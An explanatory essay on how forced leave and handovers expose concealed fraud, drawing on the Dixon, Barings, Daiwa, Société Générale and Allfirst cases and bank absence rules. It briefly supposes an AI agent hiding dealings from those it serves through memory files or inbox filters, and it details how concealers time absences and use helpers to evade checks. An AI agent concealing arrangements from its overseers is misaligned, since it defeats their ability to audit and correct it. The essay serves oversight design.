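# How Handovers Expose Hidden Dealings: Forced Absence, Successors and AI Agents

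## How a stand-in finds what the usual holder of a post hides

Employers have long made people in sensitive posts step aside temporarily while someone else does their work. Forced leave, job rotation and the compulsory change of auditors rest partly on the expectation that a replacement will see what the usual holder of a post has hidden. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) calls for staff in such posts at American banks to stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The expectation can fail, as it did for two decades in Dixon, Illinois, before a stand-in found what had been hidden.

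Dixon is a city of about 15,700 people, some 100 miles from Chicago. Rita Crundwell became its comptroller, the official in charge of the city's money, in 1983. She worked under a mayor and four part-time commissioners, each of whom earned $2,700 a year according to Chicago magazine (2012), and they left the books to her. While she was away in October 2011, Kathe Swanson, the city clerk, covered for her and asked Fifth Third Bank for all of the city's statements. One was for an account that neither Swanson nor the mayor, James Burke, had heard of.

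Patrick Garry, the FBI agent who took the case, described that statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2012). In September 2011 the account received three deposits, of $225,000, $210,000 and $350,000, for a total of $785,000. About $627,000 left it that month, through 84 cheques totalling $360,493.13 and 40 withdrawals totalling $266,605.70. The mayor did not know the account existed. Burke told Garry that none of the withdrawals looked like city business.

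Crundwell had opened the account in December 1990 in the city's name, labelled RSCDA for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account", though the city had no such fund. She moved tax money into the city's genuine Capital Development Fund account, wrote cheques on it payable to "Treasurer", and paid them into the RSCDA account. She spent the money on show horses, jewellery, vehicles and property. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* she admitted to moving $53,740,394 this way. A federal judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison, and President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024, as Shaw Local's *Biden commutes prison sentence of Rita Crundwell, former comptroller who embezzled $53M* (2024) reported.

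### Why that absence and not an earlier one

Chicago magazine describes Crundwell asking for more and more time off for horse shows from the mid-1990s onwards. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of her four weeks of paid leave, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. If absence alone were enough to expose a fraud, hers should have surfaced during those years.

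Crundwell's absence did not expose the scheme, because the hiding continued without her. Statements for the RSCDA account went to the city's post office box, and Crundwell collected the city's mail herself. When she was on holiday, she asked a relative or another city employee to collect it and set aside her own mail, including the RSCDA statements. These helpers need not have known what they were protecting. An investigator in PBS Wisconsin's broadcast of Kelly Richmond Pope's documentary *All the Queen's Horses* says that the FBI could not prove that anyone else knew of the scheme. Crundwell could also be reached while she was away. Burke told Chicago magazine that she had computers in her motor home and, according to his staff, would call back right away.

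The arrangement with the mail does not seem to have lapsed in October 2011 either, since Burke was still describing it to Garry in the present tense late that year. But Swanson changed how she asked the bank for statements. She recalls in the PBS Wisconsin broadcast that she needed them for the monthly treasurer's report. In the past, Crundwell had told her to give the bank a list of statements, and Swanson had read it out over the phone. This time she had too much work and asked for all of them. Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* adds that she had prepared the report several times before and had never seen this account, as one would expect if she had always asked from the list.

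That list was, in effect, a handover note, the description of a post that the person leaving it prepares for the person coming in. It could conceal an account by omitting it, even if everything on the list was true. A conscientious stand-in who followed the list exactly would have produced a tidy report and missed the account. Swanson found it because she was in too much of a hurry to follow the list exactly.

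Crundwell's absence probably deserves less credit than the prosecutors' version suggests, in which a replacement takes over the comptroller's duties, reviews the statements and finds the account. In Swanson's telling, the treasurer's report was work she already did, and asking for all the statements was a shortcut she might have taken on any busy day. But if Crundwell had been in the office, the envelope might well have passed through her hands, and Swanson would have had an obvious person to ask about it. A journalist in the documentary says that when officials found a figure odd, someone would send them to Crundwell, who would explain it. In October 2011 nobody was there to explain, so Swanson looked for an explanation herself and could not find one. We can only guess what would have happened with Crundwell present, and Swanson still wonders why the discovery came that day.

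### Five premises

From here on, the *predecessor* is the person or AI agent who held the post and may have hidden something in it. The *successor* is whoever takes over, temporarily or permanently, and a *stand-in* is a successor who covers the post only while the predecessor is away. A *concealed arrangement* is a dealing, debt, theft or understanding that the holder of a post hides from those the post serves. *Upkeep* means the repeated acts that keep it hidden, such as intercepting mail or renewing false entries.

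With those in hand, the argument for sending the predecessor away comes to this:

1. Hiding a concealed arrangement needs upkeep.
2. The predecessor's absence stops the upkeep.
3. The successor meets evidence that the predecessor did not control.
4. The successor recognises that evidence as a sign of something wrong.
5. The successor reports it to someone who can act.

The mechanism works only if all five premises hold, so even modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones did (a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic), all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). When a premise fails, the concealed arrangement may still come to light in some other way, such as through a tip or a police search, but the absence will not have exposed it.

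Dixon has something to show under each of the five.

Crundwell had to do a lot of work to hide the theft, and most of it recurred for as long as the theft continued. If the bank sent a statement every month, she had to keep some 250 of them out of other people's hands between 1990 and 2012. She also forged invoices from the State of Illinois to satisfy the auditors, 159 by the prosecutors' count and 179 by the city's lawyer's. At budget meetings, she blamed the missing money on a weak economy and late payments from the state.

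The second premise failed in the earlier absences. When the predecessor leaves, upkeep stops only if nobody else can do it, and anyone can fetch the mail without asking why.

The third premise depends on an *independent record*, which is evidence about the post that its holder neither wrote nor could alter. The bank's statements were such a record from the first month. Crundwell could give the account a misleading name, but she could not change the figures that the bank printed. The statements did not help the city for twenty years, because she decided which ones her colleagues saw. An independent record helps a successor only if it arrives through a channel that the predecessor does not control. Similarly, new people in other posts are little help if they rely on the same person to explain how things work. Burke counted five city councils, three mayors and three finance commissioners who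 served and left during the theft, and Crundwell had shown the newcomers how to do their jobs.

Recognition, the fourth premise, took some work. The standard technique is *reconciliation*, which means comparing two records of the same dealings and explaining every difference. Swanson did a rough version of this when she went through everything the city was doing and told Burke that she could not tie the statement to any of it. She first thought Crundwell might be hiding horse sales from the tax authorities, according to Fraud Conference News' *Sentinel Award Recipient Kathe Swanson Finally Receives Closure*. That theory was wrong, but she only needed to see that the account did not belong, and she knew the city's real accounts well enough to do so.

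Trained accountants had the same evidence at least a year or so before the clerk did, and did nothing with it. CliftonLarsonAllen, one of the largest accounting firms in the United States, worked on Dixon's books and knew of the account from the bank by 2010 at the latest, according to court documents reported by Shaw Local (2013). The account held $142,000 and was not on the firm's list of city accounts. Megan Shank, one of the firm's accountants, testified that nobody followed this up. She also accepted that an audit should have looked into the account and would probably have caught the theft. Crundwell took more than $5 million in 2010 alone. The firm said that it had not been conducting an audit that year, only compiling financial statements, which involves little or no checking. It later paid $35.15 million of a $40 million settlement with the city, according to The Bond Buyer's *Illinois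 City Settles Lawsuit Over Thieving Ex-Comptroller*; the bank paid $3.85 million and a second accounting firm $1 million. The settlement did not decide who was right about the firm's duties. The accountants were not Crundwell's successors, but there is no obvious reason why a successor who thinks checking is somebody else's job would do better.

The fifth premise came closer to failing than simplified accounts of the story suggest. Swanson did not know whom to tell, so she hid the statement in her car for three days, until the mayor, Burke, happened to come into her office. Burke at first assumed there must be an explanation. He then took the statement to the FBI, on 18 November by his own recollection, and told Swanson to tell no one, partly because he feared wronging Crundwell if they had misread it. If either of them had gone to Crundwell first, as Dixon officials usually did with puzzles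 about money, she could have offered another explanation and moved the records.

After the theft was reported, Crundwell came back from leave and kept stealing while the FBI gathered evidence. Burke and Swanson kept greeting her in the mornings for five months. Agents arrested her on 17 April 2012, and she later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for a $175,000 transfer she had ordered on 2 November 2011, after Swanson found the account.

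It helped that a bank statement is *hard information*, which can be hidden but which anyone can verify once it is found. Garry checked it against the bank's own files. Much of what people know about a colleague is *soft information*, judgements and impressions that a third party cannot verify. Burke had some of this too, and told Chicago magazine that there had been something "like an invisible screen" about Crundwell since her teens. A stand-in with only that kind of impression would have had nothing to take to the FBI office in Rockford.

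### Finding out, and expecting to be found out

So far this section has been about *detection*, in which the successor finds the concealed arrangement. A rule on leave can also work by *deterrence*, when the predecessor expects a successor to find the arrangement and so never starts it, stops early, or confesses before the handover. The same rule is meant to produce both, but detection requires the five premises to be true, while deterrence requires only that the predecessor believe them. Stand-ins who never open a file can still deter the people they replace, if those people think they will.

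Crundwell's stand-in, Swanson, found the account, but the risk of such a discovery had not deterred her. She was absent for sixteen weeks that year, which suggests that she did not fear a stand-in. Years of absences had passed without trouble, and each gave her a little more reason to expect that the next would too. The city had no complaint. She docked her own pay for the extra weeks, and Burke recalled thinking that Dixon was coming out ahead.

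Most advice on fraud assumes that the culprit avoids taking time off. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly publishes a study of fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) lists refusal to take vacations among the behavioural warning signs associated with the largest losses, at a median of $250,000. That sign may well be worth watching for, but it would not have helped identify Crundwell, who took vacations every year.

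The same study also found that the median loss was 49 per cent lower in organisations with job rotation and mandatory vacations than in those without, according to the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. This is an association, and its cause is unclear. Stand-ins may have found frauds sooner, or employees may have stolen less because they expected a stand-in. Organisations that enforce leave may also be more likely to check their accounts properly, in which case the leave itself might have little effect. The comparison also covers only cases in which somebody committed a fraud, so it leaves out any theft that the rule prevented altogether.

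Deterrence is harder to measure than detection because it doesn't produce a case with a date and a sum of money. An employer whose stand-ins have found no wrongdoing in ten years cannot tell from that alone whether the rule is working well or not at all. Measuring deterrence requires watching what people do before a handover, for instance how loan officers rate their borrowers when a colleague is about to take over those borrowers.

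### Where an AI agent's state can sit

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools, so that it can carry out a job over many steps, such as answering mail, editing files or paying invoices. Its state is whatever carries over from one step or day to the next, and it can sit in four places. The context window is the text the model is currently working from, which is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Memory files are notes the agent writes and later reloads. Outside systems hold whatever the agent has changed elsewhere, such as a mail filter, a scheduled payment, a permission or a promise to another agent. The model weights are the numbers set by training, which every copy of the same model shares. *Inherited state* means everything a replacement agent receives from or about its predecessor, including logs, memory files, permissions and open commitments.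 Starting a new session empties the context window but may leave the rest unchanged. In an agent's version of Dixon, the list of statements to ask for would be a memory file, and the relative who fetched the mail would be an inbox filter.

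## Concealment that needs constant upkeep, and concealment that does not

In Dixon, the concealment needed upkeep about once a month, when the bank statement arrived. Hidden trading needs far more, because the sums change with the market every day and somebody outside the bank keeps asking for cash. Nick Leeson at Barings, Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa and Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale all worked hard to hide enormous unauthorised trades for years, and no stand-in caught any of them.

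### Leeson's month-ends

Barings was an old London merchant bank. Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore, where he was in charge of both the trading and the staff who recorded and settled the trades. From 1992 he hid losses in an error account numbered 88888.

To keep his losses hidden, Leeson had to meet cash demands daily and disguise the account's balance monthly. When a position in futures (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date) loses money, the exchange demands the loss in cash, usually by the next day. Leeson paid these demands from SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, with money that London sent him. The account also had to look empty whenever the books closed at the end of the month. According to inspectors whom Singapore's government appointed after the collapse, from July 1992 he had the settlements staff make entries at each month-end that brought the balance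 to zero or slightly above, and reverse them afterwards.

He also hid losses by selling options, whose buyers pay a premium up front. In his own account, printed in The Independent's *How account 88888 sank Britain's oldest bank*, the premiums at the end of 1993 exactly equalled his realised loss. But these sales could also add to his losses if the market moved the wrong way. A year later the figures had grown tenfold, and he could not sell enough options to fill the gap, which left him ¥7.78 billion short.

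When a senior auditor noticed a discrepancy in January 1995, Leeson blamed it on a trade involving the American investment firm Spear, Leeds & Kellogg and produced a doctored payment statement, according to the National Library Board's *Collapse of Barings*. On 13 February the bank's head of group risk control was still dismissing a $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error", The Independent reported.

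Leeson's staff did some of the upkeep for him. They had standing instructions to shred one copy of the papers for account 88888 and give him the other, according to a report quoted by The Independent. They could keep doing this whether or not he came to work.

On 11 January 1995 Soo Yu Chuan, who headed audit and compliance at SIMEX, wrote to Barings about a $100 million shortfall in the cash backing account 88888. The Independent reported his complaint that he could not get an adequate explanation just because Leeson was away. This is close to what a leave rule is supposed to produce, since an outsider asked about the right account, by number, while the one person with a ready answer was out. Barings did not collapse until more than six weeks later, but nobody at the bank pursued the question far enough.

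By late February the shortfall was too big to explain away. Senior executives went to the Singapore office to ask Leeson about it and found that he had fled to Kuala Lumpur, according to Treasury Today's *Nick Leeson* (2015). Administrators took over the parent company on 26 February. The losses totalled £827 million.

### Iguchi's missing bonds

Iguchi traded American government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, and hid his losses for about eleven years. To cover the losses, he sold bonds that the branch held for its customers and for Daiwa itself. The bonds were held in an account at another bank, Bankers Trust, which sent Daiwa account statements. Iguchi was in charge of the branch's custody records as well as its trading, so he could falsify the statements to show the bonds he had sold as still in the account.

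A forged statement was not enough to hide a missing bond, because the owner still expected interest, which American Treasury bonds pay every six months. When a payment fell due on a bond that Iguchi had sold, he had to raise the money by selling more bonds and falsifying more records. He had to do the same when a customer wanted to sell a missing bond, and those requests could come at any time.

Iguchi ended the concealment himself in July 1995, when he confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president and put the losses at about $1.1 billion. Daiwa kept the news from American regulators for about two months, and later pleaded guilty to its own part in the concealment and paid a $340 million fine. A stand-in could have obtained a new statement directly from Bankers Trust and compared it with Iguchi's version, but we have no record of anyone doing so.

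### Kerviel's fictitious trades

Kerviel's desk at Société Générale sold warrants, which let customers bet on shares and share indices, and he was supposed to offset the risk they created for the bank. From 2005 he also placed large bets of his own on which way the market would go. By 18 January 2008 these bets totalled €49 billion. The bank lost €4.9 billion unwinding them, after subtracting the previous year's hidden profit.

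Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008) describes his methods. For each real bet, he entered one or more fictitious trades in the opposite direction so that the bank's systems showed little risk. The bank's inspectors counted 947 of these. They also found 115 pairs of fictitious purchases and sales that he used to hide profits or losses he had already made. On 1 March 2007, for instance, he "bought" 2,266,500 shares in the company Solarworld at €63 and "sold" them at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million. He used nine false provisions, which are adjustments to the valuation of a trader's book, for a similar purpose.

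A fictitious trade cannot last indefinitely, because somebody will eventually try to confirm it, settle it or match it with another record. Kerviel had worked in the offices that support traders, and he chose his entries by how long they would escape such checks. If a trade had a deferred start date, staff would not seek confirmation until a few days before that date. Trades with ClickOptions, a subsidiary of the bank, needed no confirmation, and staff compared the two companies' books only once a month. He could also leave the counterparty as "pending", which kept the trade out of the accounts until someone asked about it. Staff checked provisions at month-end. He cancelled each entry before the check, or when someone queried it, and replaced it if necessary.

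This took up a lot of his time. The 947 fictitious trades, the first of which appeared in July 2005, average about one a day. Six of the nine provisions lasted three days or less. An interim report attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008) gives the dates of fourteen periods in which he used false entries to hide his results. Eight of them lasted 18 days or less, and the two longest lasted about five months. He may have replaced entries several times within a long period, so individual entries could have lasted even less time.

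He also had to respond to unscheduled alerts. The inspectors identified 39 that were directly linked to the fraud. He dealt with them by cancelling trades, giving false explanations and, on seven occasions, forging emails.

### His holidays, and what his superiors knew

Kerviel told police that he took only four days' holiday in 2007, Balmer reported for Reuters in *Kerviel says SocGen must have known of his trades*. He said that his managers should have noticed, because a trader who takes no holiday is one "who does not want to leave his book to someone else". The remark supports the case for forced leave, but Kerviel made it while blaming his managers. He did not quite say that he had stayed at his desk to keep the false entries going, though the pattern of the entries makes that likely.

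The head of Kerviel's department formally raised his reluctance to take leave four times, twice in his annual appraisals, according to Société Générale's inspectors. Each time, Kerviel kept working. He repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted this as the reason.

Kerviel also claimed that his superiors must have known about the trades themselves, since nobody could make such profits with small positions. A spokeswoman for the Paris prosecutor confirmed he had said this, according to AP's *Societe Generale investigation opens* (2008). In Société Générale's *Kerviel case* (2016), the bank answered that he had earlier told investigators it did not know about his positions. It also pointed out that in 2014 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, upheld his conviction for forgery, breach of trust and fraudulent data entry.

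The argument continued in June 2016, when a Paris labour court decided that the bank had known of his misconduct before January 2008, because it had already seen him exceed trading limits. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2018. Martine Orange of the French news site Mediapart reported that a magistrate had said in a secretly taped conversation that the bank obviously "knew". The bank replied that the magistrate had denied the accusations. The inspectors found no sign that his superiors knew of the hidden positions, but found that his first manager had tolerated smaller bets opened and closed within a day.

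If Kerviel's superiors knew about his trades, as he claimed, his case is much weaker evidence about forced leave. He would have been hiding the trades from the control staff, and a stand-in who reported them to his superiors would have told them nothing new.

### Caught while at his desk

By the end of 2007 Kerviel had closed his bets on share indices and was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion, partly behind eight fictitious contracts with ClickOptions. On 2 January 2008 he began changing their counterparty to an outside broker. Five days later the bank's risk staff saw an enormous exposure to that broker. One employee asked him about it and later admitted that she had not understood his reply. On 9 January a colleague took over the query, Kerviel cancelled the eight contracts, and the alert disappeared from the daily report.

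The cancellation came a day too late. At 11:47 on 8 January, the Back Office had sent a copy of its data to the accountants who calculate how much capital the bank must hold. Their calculation the following week still included the eight contracts, and the figure was far too high. Kerviel then named a different bank as the true counterparty and forged emails to support the claim. On Saturday 19 January, his colleagues asked their own contact at that bank and learned that the trades were fictitious.

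He was at work throughout and kept up the concealment in the system he could reach. It failed because someone had already taken a copy that he could not change.

During the fraud, a handover took place one level above him. His direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty until April. By the end of March, the hidden position on futures had reached about €5.5 billion. The new manager, who had no trading background, checked that the desk's net position stayed within its limit. It did, because the false trades cancelled out the real ones. He did not regularly look through the database of the day's trades, where Société Générale's inspectors believed he would have found the fraud.

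### What the three cases can support

No stand-in found any of these frauds, so they support the leave rule only if we assume that the upkeep would have lapsed and the fraud would have surfaced if someone else had done the trader's job for two weeks. Britain's Financial Services Authority drew this conclusion after the Kerviel affair, saying that a continuous two-week break would help prevent a repeat, according to Personnel Today's *forced holidays could be key to beating the rogue traders*.

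The counterfactual is most convincing for Kerviel himself. Many of his entries needed attention within days, and the control staff kept sending queries that a stand-in would have had to answer. But his assistant, a member of the operations division whose job included checking him, entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected the assistant of collusion, though they could not question him. Société Générale noted that the courts later held Kerviel alone criminally liable. Even if the assistant suspected nothing, he could have gone on entering what Kerviel asked for.

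Leeson was actually absent for a time, but that was not enough to expose his concealment. Iguchi's case is harder to judge because much of the work of maintaining his concealment was tied to interest dates and customers' requests, so a two-week absence might have revealed nothing.

Famous cases probably also make concealment seem to need upkeep more often than it does. Traders' losses tend to grow, and the work of hiding them grows too, until the concealment fails or the trader gives up. These frauds are therefore likely to become public eventually, with or without a leave rule. A concealed arrangement that needs no attention is less likely to become a well-known case.

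### Concealment that needs little upkeep

Other people's routines kept these traders busy. SIMEX demanded cash, bondholders expected interest, and accountants closed the books. Where nobody makes demands or compares records, the predecessor may have little to do to keep the dealings hidden.

A completed theft may need no further concealment. For example, a purchasing manager approves one invoice from a company that does not exist, and the employer pays it and books it as an expense. The accounts balance, and although a careful successor could find the invoice in the files, the manager's holiday creates no new evidence. A holiday could expose the theft if the manager had instead taken a customer's payment and was covering the gap with the next customer's money, because the gap would have to be covered repeatedly.

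A forged asset can need just as little upkeep. Suppose a warehouse keeper has replaced a valuable item with a copy. The keeper has nothing more to do until someone examines it, and no one may ever do so if the annual stocktake only counts boxes. Iguchi had more work to do because his missing bonds paid interest and had owners who might want to sell them.

An unwritten understanding needs even less upkeep. An official might, for example, favour a contractor now in the expectation of a job later. They have no false balance to renew and only need to remember the arrangement. During the official's absence, the contractor may lose a bid it would otherwise have won, but a lost bid looks ordinary, so the absence interrupts the arrangement without exposing it.

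Some processes run by themselves. A standing payment to an accomplice goes out every month, and a mail filter can divert a supplier's complaints for years. These processes involve plenty of upkeep, but the predecessor did all the work on the first day, when setting them up. An AI agent's inbox filter works the same way.

Forced leave does not by itself expose any of these. It may help by giving a successor the time and access to look for them, but the result then depends on how hard the successor looks. A leave rule is also a poor substitute for other checks, because it works by interrupting upkeep, and much of that upkeep is needed only because somebody else is checking.

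### A simple model

How much an absence can do depends on how often upkeep falls due. The following model is an illustration, and its intervals are invented.

Suppose the predecessor must do a task every T days to keep an arrangement hidden, and is away for L days. Assume the absence starts at a random point in the cycle, nobody else can do the task, and the predecessor cannot do it early. The chance that the task falls due during the absence is then L/T, or 1 if L is at least T.

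| Upkeep due every | 4 days away | 14 days away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 57% | 100% |
| 30 days | 13% | 47% |
| 90 days | 4% | 16% |
| 365 days | 1% | 4% |

With monthly upkeep, the chance that upkeep falls due during an absence rises from 13 to 47 per cent if the absence is extended from Kerviel's four days to a fortnight. With yearly upkeep, a fortnight's absence gives only a 4 per cent chance. Over seven yearly absences the chance rises to 24 per cent, since 1 − (1 − 14/365)⁷ ≈ 0.24, but only if the leave falls at an unrelated time each year. If the task is always due in December and the predecessor always goes away in August, seven absences are no more likely to include it than one. Even when upkeep falls due during an absence, someone still has to see the result, understand it and report it.

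An absence is more likely to interrupt a concealment that depends on several recurring tasks. With two monthly tasks on unrelated dates, the chance that a fortnight's absence includes the date of at least one is about 72 per cent. Kerviel varied his techniques so that he would not face the same control staff too often, and each variation may have given him another date to remember.

The employer can also shorten T, the time between checks. *SG moves on from Kerviel* reported that, after the fraud, Société Générale planned to compare trades with internal counterparties every day instead of every month. In the model, that raises the chance that a check falls within a four-day absence from 13 per cent to certainty. Daily checks would also make such trades much harder to use while the trader is in the office, so the benefit would not come from the leave rule alone.

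### How a predecessor can beat the odds

In the model, the absence starts at random, but people usually choose their holidays. Leeson's false entries were due at month-end, so their dates were predictable. Someone with only that task could leave on the 5th and return on the 19th every month, and the chance of missing an entry would be zero instead of 47 per cent. The chance rises again if the employer picks the dates and gives little notice.

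Advance notice of an absence gives a trader time to prepare. Kerviel's deferred trades typically had a settlement date about 30 days away, and staff sought confirmation only five days before it. A false trade entered on his last afternoon could therefore have stayed in place for about 25 days, long enough to cover a two-week holiday. If he left the real bet unchanged, the false trade would keep offsetting it however the market moved.

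He could not have prepared so easily for the queries. The 39 alerts directly linked to his fraud were spread over about nineteen months, roughly one every fifteen days. If they had arrived at random, the chance of at least one during a two-week absence would have been around 60 per cent. This figure is rough because the alerts came in clusters, mostly in 2007.

A helper changes the calculation more. If the helper does the upkeep nine times out of ten, the 47 per cent chance of a lapse falls to about 5 per cent. The helper need not understand the task, as in Dixon. The predecessor can also do the upkeep remotely, as John Rusnak, a currency trader at the American bank Allfirst, was able to trade while on holiday. A helper who can telephone the predecessor can also deal with queries. In July 2007, when the Middle Office asked Kerviel's assistant about a discrepancy, the assistant went to Kerviel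 for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. Kerviel could have given the same explanation by phone while away.

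## What counts as being absent

The second premise is that the predecessor can't keep up hidden dealings while absent. This fails if someone like Kerviel can carry on by phone, so an employer has to decide what counts as being absent.

The Federal Reserve issued detailed guidance on what counts as being absent in a December 1996 letter. The letter mentions recent trading losses "caused by illegal activities" without naming a bank, but the Barings and Daiwa affairs had both become public in 1995. The guidance still applies, and an October 2025 revision only removed references to reputational risk.

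A bank first has to work out which of its positions are sensitive. The Fed has in mind people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or get at its books, and anyone who can influence them. It worries most about trading and wire transfers, particularly where the same people also reconcile the accounts. The conditions for their absence each answer a different way of keeping a concealed arrangement going:

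| Condition | What can happen without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least two consecutive weeks away | The employee does the upkeep just before leaving and just after returning | Kerviel took four days' holiday in 2007 |
| Long enough for all pending transactions to clear | A false entry made on the last afternoon outlasts the absence | Kerviel's trades with deferred start dates |
| No access, in person or electronically | The employee does the upkeep from elsewhere | Rusnak traded on holiday |
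| No instructions carried out by colleagues | A helper does the upkeep | Crundwell had others collect her mail |
| Another employee does the daily work | Awkward questions wait for the employee's return | SIMEX could not get an adequate answer while Leeson was away |

The two weeks are a minimum. If a bank's trades take a month to settle, the second condition, read literally, requires the trader to stay away for a month. Lawyers and investigators have since summarized the 1996 guidance as a two-week rule, leaving out the condition about pending transactions.

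The Federal Reserve describes the last condition as "of primary importance", because a colleague who processes the absent employee's work is most likely to notice something unusual in it. If the work waits until the employee returns, the employee deals with the evidence personally.

The guidance lets banks rotate people between jobs instead of sending them on leave, and the Fed suggests this for small banks in particular. Banks can also grant exceptions if they document them and tell the internal auditors who is excused and why. The auditors should check both that people follow the policy and whether they could get around it, including through electronic access.

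### Stricter and looser versions

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, recommends the same two weeks in its manual for bank examiners. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) applies the recommendation to officers and employees generally, not just to those in sensitive positions. It also explains the reason more fully. An embezzler usually has to be present to manipulate records and to "respond to inquiries from customers or other employees". The manual warns that most or all of the benefit may be lost if nobody takes over the absent person's duties. Its paragraph on vacations does not mention remote access, so a bank has to work out for itself that an employee with a laptop could get around the policy while away.

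New York began with a similar rule and then loosened it. In 1996 the state's banking regulator told banks to send people in sensitive positions away for two consecutive weeks every year. Banks could make exceptions, but the regulator advised against excusing the same person repeatedly, which makes sense because someone with a concealed arrangement has the strongest reason to keep asking.

In November 2022 the New York Department of Financial Services replaced this with a rule that lets each bank set the length of the absence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Required Absence Guidance Issued by New York Department of Financial Services* (2022) describes the complaints that led to the change. Small banks said they lacked the staff to cover a two-week absence, and several respondents argued that technology had made employees easier to monitor.

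The new version is more precise about access than the old one. Physical absence means the bank bars the employee from their usual office space and deactivates their door-access devices. Electronic absence means the bank cuts off their access to its applications. But a bank may apply the restrictions in tiers, for example by blocking the accounting systems but not email and instant messaging. An absent employee could then still answer questions, which is part of what the FDIC wanted to prevent. The regulator also asks banks to treat people with privileged access to computer systems, such as IT managers, as holding sensitive positions.

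Mayer Brown points out that the Fed's guidance did not change and that examiners often rely on it, although it is not legally binding. A bank that answers to both regulators would be unwise to shorten the two-week absence without asking the Fed first.

India's central bank, by contrast, requires the leave to come without warning. Its 2021 rule makes banks send people in sensitive positions on leave for at least ten working days in a single spell every year, Lele reported in *Send bank staff in sensitive operations on leave without intimation*. The rule covers treasury operations and currency chests, which are vaults of banknotes. It replaced a 2015 circular, and came after a huge fraud at Punjab National Bank was discovered in 2018.

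Surprise brings the start of the absence closer to the random date that the L/T model assumed. It also leaves less time to write a selective handover note, although an honest employee has less time to write a helpful one too. The surprise must lessen a little as the year goes on, since anyone who has not had their forced absence by November can guess that it is coming soon.

### John Rusnak's holidays

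Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks (AIB). He had probably been hiding losses since about 1997, and by February 2002 they came to $691.2 million. AIB hired Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy, and the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz to investigate. They had 30 days, and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so their *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks* (2002) presents its findings as preliminary.

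Rusnak's main device was a pair of fictitious options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price, and it costs a lot when that price is well above the market. Rusnak would record that he had sold such an option on Japanese yen to a bank in, say, Tokyo, and bought another from the same bank at the same fixed price. The two premiums cancelled out, so no money changed hands. But the option he had "sold" expired that same day, while the one he had "bought" typically ran for about a month. Once the first had expired, Allfirst's books showed only a valuable option that it had apparently paid for, which offset losses on his real trades. When that option was due to expire, he replaced it with a new one.

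These pairs made no sense, because an option that lasts a month ought to cost more than an otherwise identical one that lasts a day. Nobody at Allfirst questioned them. The bank produced no report of options that expired on the day of sale, and the employee who was supposed to confirm Rusnak's trades with the other bank did not confirm these. Rusnak seems to have persuaded him that there was nothing to confirm if no cash changed hands. Calling Tokyo or Singapore would also have meant working in the middle of the night.

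Some of the upkeep was much more frequent. Rusnak put false late-afternoon trades into a spreadsheet that a risk employee used to estimate how much he could lose. AIB's staff later found such entries on 52 of the 58 days they sampled from a three-month period. For a time the bank also valued his trades using exchange rates that passed through his own computer, where he could alter them. A risk analyst objected to this in July 2000, and a colleague told her that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate feed. The bank did not fix the problem until October 2001. Keeping Rusnak out of the office would not have been enough while the rates still passed through his computer.

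Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on holiday, which in the investigators' view defeated the two-week rule. The bank did not control remote access to its systems, and nobody checked the monitoring it did have. Rusnak also traded from home and at night. When he was away from his desk, he would discuss his positions with the trader who sat next to him. That colleague, who denied knowing of anything improper, was the obvious person to stand in for Rusnak, but from June 2001 Rusnak was his boss.

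Two weeks without a computer might not have exposed Rusnak's fictitious options, since a pair he entered on his last afternoon could have lasted until he returned. The spreadsheet was more likely to expose him, because he supplied false figures almost every day, and without them the bank's estimate of his risk would probably have jumped within days. Somebody would still have had to act on the jump, and Allfirst's staff were used to explaining such things away. When Rusnak exceeded a $100 million credit limit with the Swiss bank UBS by $86 million, they put it down to "trader error".

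### How Allfirst found out

Rusnak was at work when his scheme was exposed. In early December 2001 a supervisor in the back office, which confirms and settles trades, saw two option tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. The employee said they didn't need confirming because they offset each other and the counterparties were in Asia. The supervisor replied that all trades needed confirming, and that these two did not offset each other because they expired on different dates. The supervisor says he told the employee to confirm them, but the employee remembers being told to "look into" it. When the employee reported no problem, the supervisor assumed the employee had made the calls to confirm the trades.

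The following month Allfirst's treasurer, David Cronin, came back from a holiday in Ireland. He had ordered Rusnak to tie up less of the bank's money, and by the end of the year the amount had fallen below $150 million, as he wanted. In mid-January it jumped to well over $200 million in one day. Cronin was also astonished to see that the bank's currency trading for December came to $25 billion. By his own account, he decided to have Rusnak's positions closed because that would reveal any problems.

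The back-office supervisor heard about the closure and checked on 30 January whether Rusnak was still trading. He found more tickets without confirmations, and a search turned up twelve. This time the employee had to phone the Asian banks that night. Some had no such options on their books, and others did not trade them.

To keep the bank from dealing directly with its counterparties, Rusnak offered to get the confirmations from the broker. By the morning of 1 February he had left twelve of them on the employee's desk. He had made them on his own computer, with logos, and kept them in a file called "fake docs". The back office thought they looked bogus and insisted on phoning. Rusnak said that its questions would drive him to quit, and his boss warned that people in the back office would lose their jobs if the bank lost his profits. Rusnak promised to call on Sunday night with the broker's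 phone number, but he never did, and on Monday 4 February he did not come to work.

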